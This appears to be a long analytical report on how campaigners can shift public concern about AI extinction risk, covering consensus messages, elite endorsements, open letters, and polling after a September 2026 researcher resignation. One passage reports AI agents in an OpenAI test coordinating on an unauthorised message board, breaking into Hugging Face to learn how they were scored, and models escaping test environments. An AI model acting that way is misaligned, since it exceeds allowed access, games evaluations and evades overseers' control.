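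Yudkowsky and Soares gave their book a title that expresses certainty, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and far more people will see the title than will read the book. They believe it, so they are not being dishonest, but a campaigner who puts the risk at 10% would be dishonest to repeat it as their own view. The Harvard audience became more worried without accepting the title's claim. After an hour with Soares, its average estimate was 57%.

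## Using expert and elite endorsement

Someone who sees only the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has little to judge it by except who wrote it and who recommends it. Campaigners often try to persuade such people by pointing to others who already agree. They can use a consensus message or an elite cue, which work differently.

A consensus message is a statement of how many experts in a field agree on something, for example that 97% of climate scientists think people are changing the climate. It works by correcting a mistaken idea of what experts think, so it needs experts who mostly agree. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, expert or other prominent person that people use instead of judging the argument themselves. People often learn from it what their own side thinks. If a well-known Republican calls for a ban on superintelligence, other Republicans learn what someone like them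 thinks about a ban, even if they learn nothing about AI. An elite cue doesn't need agreement among experts, but it can put off people who dislike the person giving it.

### The gateway belief model

Most research on consensus messages is about climate change. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, proposed that people's perception of how much scientists agree is a "gateway" to their other beliefs. In their account, people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree will believe more strongly that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, which will make them worry more and eventually support more action.

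The researchers tested this on 1,104 Americans. Most read one of ten versions of the 97% message, and a control group read unrelated news. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points. The researchers then calculated how strongly changes in each belief were associated with changes in the next. On 100-point scales, for example, each extra point of perceived agreement was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, and each extra point of worry with 0.19 points more support for action.

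These links are weak, and multiplying them makes the final effect tiny. A rise of 12.8 points in perceived agreement implies about 1.5 points more belief in climate change, 1.9 points more belief that humans cause it, and 1.3 points more worry. The resulting rise in support for action is

1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.5 points out of 100.

Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, argued that the experiment had not established even that. Participants were randomly assigned to see the message or not, but the original paper compared the two groups' final views only on scientific agreement. Kahan compared their other views and found differences of 1.3 points in belief that climate change is happening and 2.5 points in support for action, neither distinguishable from zero. The links between one belief and the next were only correlations, which could arise if people who became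 more worried for any reason also became more supportive of action.

Kahan was right that the experiment had not shown an effect on support, but it was too small to rule one out. The control group had only about 100 people. Kahan's figures imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting an effect of half a point.

The model's proposers defended it in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* and pointed to a larger experiment. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, reported an experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. This time every outcome rose compared with that group. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) then tested the message on 10,527 people. The table gives both sets of results in standard deviations.

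| Outcome | United States | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 |

In both studies the message changed people's beliefs about what scientists think far more than it changed their own views. The effect on support for action was small in the United States and undetectable across the 27 countries. Part of the difference may be that the Americans had initially guessed that 67% of climate scientists agreed, while the international participants, two-thirds of whom had a university degree, had guessed 85% and so had less to learn.

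*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, and found the same gap. Seeing one message about the scientific consensus raised perceived agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. This put the average person who saw a message at around the 71st percentile of the comparison group for perceived agreement and around the 55th for belief.

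Some people may not see why agreement among scientists counts as evidence. In *Boosting Understanding and Identification of Scientific Consensus* (Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2021), researchers first taught Americans with false beliefs why it does and how to recognise a consensus. The lesson made a consensus message about genetically engineered food more effective, but it may not have helped with climate change.

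In the large American experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did in response to the climate message, probably because their estimates were lower to begin with. The 27-country study found the same for people on the right and for people who distrusted climate scientists. In some earlier experiments the message backfired with certain conservatives, but this seems to be unusual.

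### A consensus message that changed behaviour

The most impressive result comes from the Czech Republic during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) first surveyed doctors through the country's medical chamber, which every doctor has to join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the vaccines. The public's average guess was 61%, and the most common guess was 50%. The researchers suspected that people guessed too low because journalists gave equal time to doctors on each side.

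In March 2021, before most Czechs could get a vaccine, the researchers showed charts of the doctors' answers to half of a sample of 2,101 adults. From July to November, when any adult could get one, the vaccination rate was 70–75% in the control group and stayed about 4 percentage points higher among people who had seen the charts. Participants reported their own vaccinations, but the researchers checked many of the reports against official certificates and a separate survey and found almost no false ones.

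Few messages have changed what people did eight months later. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The analysis the researchers planned in advance gives an estimate of 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 6.6. Two weeks after seeing the charts, people's estimates of how many doctors trusted the vaccines were only 5 points higher than the control group's, which is a little puzzling. Either a small correction was enough for some people, or the charts also worked in another way, for example by reassuring people that doctors were taking the vaccine themselves.

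The result did not carry over to Poland. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, found that Poles who thought scientists agreed about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines were much more favourable to vaccination. But two experiments that raised people's estimates of that agreement did not detectably change their attitudes or intentions. When the first experiment ran in December 2021, vaccines had been free and plentiful for months and 48% of Poles were still unvaccinated. Many of them had probably made up their minds, whereas the Czechs had heard the message before they had to decide. The Polish experiments had only about 1,660 participants in total, so they could also have missed a small effect.

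If timing explains the difference, it favours campaigners on AI, since most people have not settled their views. In other respects, vaccination is a much easier case. Doctors were choosing whether to take the same vaccine as everyone else, so their answers were direct advice. People could follow that advice in one visit to a clinic, and the vaccine protected them personally. People who learn that AI researchers are worried have no similar way to protect themselves.

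### What AI researchers agree on

Campaigners on AI also lack a figure like 97% or 89%. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disaster at 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% put it at 10% or more. Many others thought it was close to zero.

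Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey of Czech doctors also had a low response rate (24%), but vaccination records later showed that 88% of all Czech doctors had been vaccinated, close to what the survey implied. Nobody can check AI researchers' answers this way.

Even if the survey is accurate, reporting it could make people less worried, as the 5% figure may have done in the AI Impacts polls. In a June 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, the median American put the risk at 15%, so hearing that the typical researcher says 5% would give most people a reason to lower their estimate.

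The effect of a consensus message, however, depends on what people already think researchers believe. People who assume that serious scientists regard the subject as science fiction would be surprised to learn that half of them see at least a 5% chance of disaster, while people who have read several interviews with worried scientists might have expected a higher figure. Campaigners should find out whether people more often underestimate or overestimate researchers' concern before paying to correct the mistake.

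Telling people that experts partly agree can also have little effect, or do harm. In the 27-country study, adding that 88% of climate scientists call climate change a crisis had no further effect on belief, worry or support for action. The researchers suggested that 88% might be too low to convince people, although most participants had also already guessed about right. *The gateway (mis)belief model* reports that support for an environmental policy was lower when people heard that 80% of scientists agreed than when they heard that 98% did. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found that messages describing low agreement reduced people's estimates of agreement about as much as messages describing high agreement raised them. A headline that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% risk could therefore leave readers thinking mainly about the half who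 see a lower risk.

Larger majorities agree on some other points. About 70% of the researchers in the 2023 survey wanted AI safety research given higher priority. Severin Field conducted a smaller survey of 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table lists what a campaigner could truthfully say.

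| Claim | Basis | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more | 2023 survey | The other half put it at 5% or less |
| Most AI researchers want more priority for safety research | 2023 survey, about 70% | They may have other dangers in mind |
| Most AI experts think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field's survey, 78% | The sample was small, and concern is not a probability |
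| Experts do not agree that superintelligence would be safe | The spread of answers in both surveys | This would be true even if only a large minority were worried |

The last claim is probably the most useful, because disagreement among experts supports it. Regulators don't approve a new medicine while specialists are still arguing about whether it kills people. The claim is also likely to stay true for longer than any percentage, because both surveys were done before 2026 and researchers who have watched AI advance since then may answer differently.

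### Following leaders

Most people never see a survey of experts and are more likely to see a politician or celebrity take a position. The standard account of how this affects public opinion comes from the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. As the Social Science Research Council summarises it, people rarely have fixed attitudes on particular issues. When asked for an opinion, they put one together from whichever ideas come to mind most easily, and most of those ideas came from political leaders through the media.

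Zaller's model has three stages, called receive, accept and sample. According to the Niskanen Center, people who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to come across messages about it and understand them. But knowledgeable people are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values, and so better at resisting it. The people most likely to change their minds can therefore be those who pay moderate attention. The invented figures below illustrate this for people whose party loyalties go against the message.

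| Attention to politics | Hears the message | Accepts it, if heard | Changes their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Medium | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 20% | 18% |

If leaders of both parties say the same thing, nobody has a partisan reason to resist it, and the people who follow politics most closely should move furthest towards it. If the leaders disagree, those same people should move furthest apart. So if Zaller is right, a campaign on AI risk has a lot to lose from becoming associated with one party.

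Experiments and recent history show that many people adopt their political leaders' positions. A London School of Economics article (LSE, 2020) gives the example of Republican voters, who had supported free trade for years but quickly turned against it when Donald Trump attacked trade agreements in 2016. It also describes research in which party members followed their leaders even on policies outside the mainstream.

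Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several policies, so in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* Barber and Pope could tell people about his actual statements and test whether Republicans would follow him in either direction. The most likely to follow him were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and, more surprisingly, people who called themselves conservatives.

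This influence has limits. *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?* found that Republicans were less willing to follow Trump in a liberal direction on issues that mattered to them personally. When he took a conservative position on such an issue, they followed more readily than usual. Zaller later conceded in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that his book had overstated the importance of the opinions that leaders can create in surveys, and understated the force of opinions they can't easily shape.

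Cues seem likely to work well on AI risk, because few people know much about it or rank it among their main concerns. In April 2023, the parties had not yet given Americans many cues on the issue. Rethink Priorities found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause on AI research, though Democrats were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. A campaign that recruits the first prominent politician to speak out could gain that politician's supporters but lose the politician's opponents.

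### What *Nature* lost by endorsing Biden

An endorsement can also damage the person or organisation giving it. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president, largely because of how Trump had handled the pandemic. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read about the endorsement and half about the journal's new visual design.

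Reading about the endorsement reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as an informed source of advice by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants, 23% of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37% of those in the control group. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose only slightly. The endorsement had no detectable effect on either group's opinion of Biden or Trump.

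Trust in *Nature* fell most among Trump supporters who had not expected it to endorse anyone. This suggests that they had learned something about the journal, and were not just annoyed at being reminded of politics. It also means that an organisation with a reputation for neutrality stands to lose the most trust by making an endorsement.

Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence for the loss of trust in scientists.

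Zhang contrasts this result with an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which scientists who argued for climate policies lost little or no credibility, so it does not mean that scientists should avoid politics altogether. Calling for AI companies to submit to safety tests is more like arguing for a policy than backing a candidate. But the distinction could disappear if one party adopted safety tests and the other opposed them.

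### Three public statements about AI

People worried about AI have relied heavily on endorsement. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute asked governments to impose the pause if the companies refused. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading company paused.

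Many people polled supported a pause on AI development, but the letter's famous signatories may have had little to do with that. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by two to one. YouGov found support close to 60% whether or not its question mentioned the letter.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this one too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept the statement short so that people could sign it even if they disagreed about everything else, and it therefore didn't specify what anyone should do.

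In Rethink Priorities' poll that June, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The poll did not measure whether the signatures had persuaded anyone. It also found that 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, compared with 72% in Rethink Priorities' April poll. This comparison is only a rough guide to the publicity's effect, because a difference that small could easily be chance and other news about AI appeared in the same weeks. Still, the most prominent expert warning of that year seems to have had little immediate effect on everyday worry.

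The statement may have mattered in ways that a poll of the public would not detect. Anyone who had raised the subject at work or in a newspaper before then risked looking like a fan of science fiction, but now they could point to a list of eminent scientists. The commenter in the 2013 *MIRI strategy* thread had hoped senior academics would provide this kind of credibility.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter statement with a stronger demand. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. This makes good use of disagreement among experts, since the ban would last as long as they disagreed. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

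Such a mixed list makes sense in light of Zaller's and Zhang's work. A conservative and a liberal can each find someone they trust on it, so neither can easily dismiss the statement as the other side's project, though each can also find someone they can't stand. Whether people pay more attention to the names they like or the ones they dislike probably depends on which names their usual news sources mention. A poll the institute published around the same time found that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. That again measures existing support, not the effect of the signatures.

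### Do insiders warn in order to sell?

Many critics were unimpressed that the heads of AI companies had signed a warning about AI. They argued that saying a product might end civilisation helps convince investors that it is powerful. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, argued in 2023 that large companies want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. These suspicions had some basis. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a government agency to license the most capable AI systems, and Musk had registered a new AI company weeks before the pause letter appeared with his signature.

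The charge of marketing explains some signatures much better than others. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said that this made it easier to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio is a university professor, so neither needed to advertise a chatbot. Yudkowsky was also making the argument about AI's dangers before any of the companies existed, and Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

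The companies' later behaviour is harder to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. This counts against the idea that OpenAI welcomes any regulation that would burden competitors, but it fits the more cynical view that companies like warnings as long as nothing binding follows. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 sentence, which made no demands, but not the 2025 call for a ban. They might have been protecting their businesses, or they might sincerely think that a ban would fail and that a careful company should keep competing.

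A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the person giving it has a selfish motive, though it may still be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company head would issue a warning with 80% probability if the danger were real and 60% if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. Hearing the warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to about 13%. Now suppose a retired scientist would issue a warning with 50% probability if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 36%. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a campaign should prefer signatories who would have kept quiet if they were not worried. The campaign should not repeat the calculation for every name on a list, because scientists who have read the same papers and talked to each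 other are not independent witnesses.

People seem to discount endorsements that look bought. In survey experiments, party supporters were less inclined to follow their party when they learned that lobbyists or donors had influenced its position. People might well treat AI companies' warnings the same way. AI researchers' warnings in September 2026 raised the question of motive again, because they also came from insiders.

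### Testing who should deliver the warning

The cleanest test of who should warn the public would give everyone the same text and vary only the name attached to it. Existing studies on AI come close to this but don't do it. YouGov varied whether people heard about the pause letter, but not who had signed it. Engagious found company heads' warnings less convincing to conservatives than to liberals, but then replaced those warnings with the Hugging Face break-in instead of trying other messengers. The result still suggests a real event can make up for the lack of a trusted messenger.

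A proper test could attribute the same warning to an AI company head, a university scientist, a Republican senator, a Democratic senator or nobody. It would need to be large, because the most important question is whether a messenger affects Democrats and Republicans differently. If 40% of people would be concerned anyway, detecting a four-point change from adding one name takes about 4,800 people in total. Detecting a four-point difference between that name's effects on Democrats and Republicans takes about 19,200, because researchers have to compare four groups instead of two. A campaign with a smaller budget could still look for very large reactions, like the one Zhang found.

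The researchers should also ask how much people trust the messenger after reading the warning. If Zhang had measured only opinions of Biden and Trump, the study would not have shown that *Nature*'s endorsement reduced trust in the journal among Trump supporters.

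## What the AI researchers' warnings of September 2026 did to public opinion

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him, and his posts drew more than 100 million views within days. No survey experiment could match the scale of this expert endorsement, but there was no control group. Polls that month found most Americans worried about what AI might do to humanity. However, few of the poll questions had been asked before, and concern about extinction had already been rising since 2025.

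### From the July break-in to the resignation

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. The testing organisation METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects quoted the investigators' finding that the agents knew the hacking was out of scope and "sometimes expressed ethical hesitation", but that this very rarely limited what they did.

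Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thought the incident was less alarming than it sounds, because the agents were still trying to do the task OpenAI had set and had found an unexpected way to do it. The commenter replied that somebody will eventually give an AI bad instructions, so following instructions isn't enough to make it safe. Lambert's reading is also only partly reassuring because, according to the extinction argument, even an AI with an ordinary goal will have reasons to get around the limits people set.

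OpenAI and Anthropic made similar announcements about a week apart. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that models from both companies had escaped their testing environments and gained access to real computer systems, and that both companies paused some tests. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

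On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent about three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. According to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, published by Axios, Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

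Other researchers, officials and politicians responded within days. The reactions below come from Axios, The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

| Person | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" |
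| Samuel Marks | Researcher, Anthropic | Said that more senior employees were generally more concerned |
| Paul Christiano | New board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently without better safety methods |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher, formerly at Google | Considered a 10% risk of extinction a reasonable estimate |
| Gary Marcus | AI researcher | Knew of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone |
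| Emil Michael | Chief technology officer, US Defense Department | Dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" |
| David Sacks | Chair of the president's council of science advisers | Wanted Anthropic's stock-market listing paused while someone investigated the claims |
| Ted Cruz | Republican senator | Called the risk "scary as hell" |
| Bernie Sanders | Independent senator | Proposed a ban on superintelligence |

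An Anthropic spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and was building some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The Next Web describes two bills in Congress. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would create oversight of advanced models, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until safety rules were in place.

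Some people suspected that the warnings were marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. This is hard to believe of Coxon, who said that he had left two months before he would have received his shares. Marketing also seems an unlikely motive for Hubinger, because telling investors that the company can't yet control its future product would probably put them off. His warning also led a presidential adviser to call for a halt to the share sale.

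Lambert, who had a better objection, thought Coxon was sincere but believed that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of almost religious intensity that distorts their judgment. If he is right, their willingness to give up money shows that they believe the warning but is little evidence that it is true. Lambert considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he took AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

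### Why this warning spread

Better-known people had already given much the same warning. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and criticised its approach to safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" got about one million views in two days. Lichtenberg counts at least four such earlier resignations or joint statements since 2023, including Hinton's departure from Google.

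The Hugging Face break-in may help explain what had changed since February, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lambert argued that the break-in and AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs had made outsiders more ready to listen. The employees' open letter also followed the break-in, and its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, yet it caused a much smaller reaction. The letter asked for tools to control the pace of development, which is harder to picture than one person quitting because the work might kill everyone.

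Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that AI needs. Several polls found that most people came to oppose them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought it was not good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to pause or restrict construction. People who already resent an industry may be quicker to believe that it is reckless, though the only evidence for this is that the resentment came first.

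Hubinger's reply probably mattered too. He still led a team meant to make the technology safe, whereas Coxon was an unknown employee who was leaving. His 10% figure was not especially high by the public's own standards. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, the median American put the risk of extinction at 15%, though not necessarily within a decade. Axios suggests that people heard 10% as a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds of catastrophe for its next generation of aircraft. People may be alarmed by a low percentage from the manufacturer even if the same percentage from a survey of researchers would reassure them. Nobody has tested this, but an experiment on messengers could usefully include it.

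Coxon also had help with publicity. According to Lambert, Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that advocacy groups also knew in advance, but he didn't think anyone involved had expected the post to spread so far.

Luck may explain much of the rest of Coxon's reach. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A small accident, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine whether a cascade starts. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether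 he was right.

All these explanations fit, and we can't rank them from a single case. Another researcher who resigns with a similar post would probably get an audience closer to Leike's or Sharma's than to Coxon's.

The audience was also smaller than the 100 million views suggest. Some news reports counted these as 100 million people, but one person can view a post many times, and some viewers were presumably outside the United States. Even a person's first view may mean only that the post passed across their screen.

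### Concern before September

Few polls on AI are repeated, as Our World in Data points out. The best series on extinction comes from YouGov, which has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. YouGov (2023) first put the question to a very large sample in April, and YouGov repeated it that November. MarketingProfs reported a third result from late 2024, YouGov (2025) published two more, and YouGov (2026) asked again five months before Coxon's resignation.

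| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Concern fell by ten points in the first 20 months, then recovered almost completely. The later polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between any two has a margin of five to six points. The eight-point rise between March 2025 and April 2026 is therefore probably real, but the one-point difference between April 2023 and April 2026 could easily be due to chance.

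The fall in concern is evidence against warnings having a lasting effect. Shortly after the first reading, Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Concern still fell, though it might have fallen further without these events.

The recovery makes the September reading harder to interpret. At its average rate of increase since March 2025, concern would have reached about 48% by September 2026 even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. At the slower rate since June 2025, it would have reached 46%. A September reading of 49% would therefore be only weak evidence that the warnings had any effect, while 60% would be much stronger evidence.

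The results are not perfectly comparable, even though the wording was identical. The question was the last of three in April 2023, but in April 2026 it came after a long series of other questions about AI, including one about harms such as deepfakes and job losses, which could have made people more worried. The share who were not sure also rose, from 13% to 18%. Among people who gave an opinion, about 53% were concerned in 2023 and 54% in 2026, which again suggests little overall change.

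Answers to broader questions show a different pattern. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026 and never moved by more than two points in between, so public concern can rise quickly and stay high. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when millions of people first tried such a system, but it also coincided with the pause letter and other warnings, so it is hard to say which mattered. Gallup (2026) found a smaller recent change. The share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%.

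### The September polls

Newspapers reported the first polls after the warnings as evidence that the country was frightened. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appear to describe the same poll. The Express Tribune's headline is the most accurate of the three, because about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, and people can see a moderate risk without being afraid.

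Three other polls followed in the second half of the month.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm humans, and wanted to slow its development but not stop it |
| Economist/YouGov | Conducted 18 to 21 September | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious |
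| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

The CBS result is from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the Economist/YouGov result is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the last is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

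Quinnipiac's 73% can't be compared directly with YouGov's 45% from April, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten human survival", and YouGov asked whether it will cause the end of the human race. It is easier to be concerned about a potential threat. The answer options probably mattered as well. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion, while 18% of YouGov's were not sure. Leaving out the unsure people would raise YouGov's April figure to 54%, which removes about a third of the 28-point difference before counting any effect Coxon had.

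Quinnipiac repeated one question exactly: in September, 53% of Americans thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is the cleanest comparison of opinion before and after the warnings, and it suggests that they did not make people more negative about AI in general. It is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because a person could start to fear superintelligence without changing their mind about whether a chatbot helps them at work.

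Another question in the Quinnipiac poll gives some reason to doubt that people had taken in the researchers' argument. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly warning about autonomous agents. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments, which is a reasonable worry but leads to different policies.

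Even if pollsters had repeatedly asked identical questions, the cause of any change in opinion would be uncertain. Kokotajlo's interview came out on the same day as Coxon's posts, the summer's break-ins were still in the news, and two AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Almost any American could have heard about the warnings, so there is no control group. Britain can't serve as one either, because British politicians were also discussing the warnings, and YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in response to the same week of warnings.

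Comparing people who had read the posts with people who hadn't wouldn't reliably show whether the posts changed opinion, because people who follow news about AI already differ from everyone else. In YouGov's late 2024 poll, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. A survey in September could find a similar gap between readers and non-readers even if the posts had persuaded nobody.

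A pollster who was interviewing people when the news broke could do better by comparing those who answered just before with those who answered just after. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 50%, the pollster would need about 1,600 people in each group, more than YouGov interviewed in its entire April poll. Researchers could also show Coxon's posts to a random half of a sample of people who had not seen them. This would measure the effect of reading the warning but miss the effect of seeing friends, senators and television presenters take it seriously, which may have mattered more.

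### Liberals and conservatives

The most striking change since 2023 is that more liberals worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

These figures cover two points in time, so they don't show whether liberals changed their minds before or after Coxon resigned, or how opinion moved in between. Concern among all Americans fell to 36% in late 2024, so conservatives may well have become less worried and then returned to their earlier level of concern.

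Other surveys help to date the split, although most of them asked about something slightly different.

| Date | Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 56% | 45% |
| February to March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| March to April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
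| August 2026 | Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 44% | 56% |
| 18 to 21 September 2026 | Consider AI's risks very serious | 53% | 29% |

The first and fourth rows come from Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). On the same measure, the parties reversed positions, with Democrats losing 12 points of confidence in AI and Republicans gaining 11. The later reading was in August, so the September warnings can't have caused the reversal. The second row, from YouGov, also shows a gap between the parties well before the warnings, though about technology in general.

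The evidence for an early partisan split is weaker on extinction from AI specifically. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI in October 2025. In April 2026, concern about extinction was four points higher among Democrats than Republicans, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly ten points. Independents, at 38%, were less concerned than supporters of either party, whereas on a partisan issue they would normally fall between the two.

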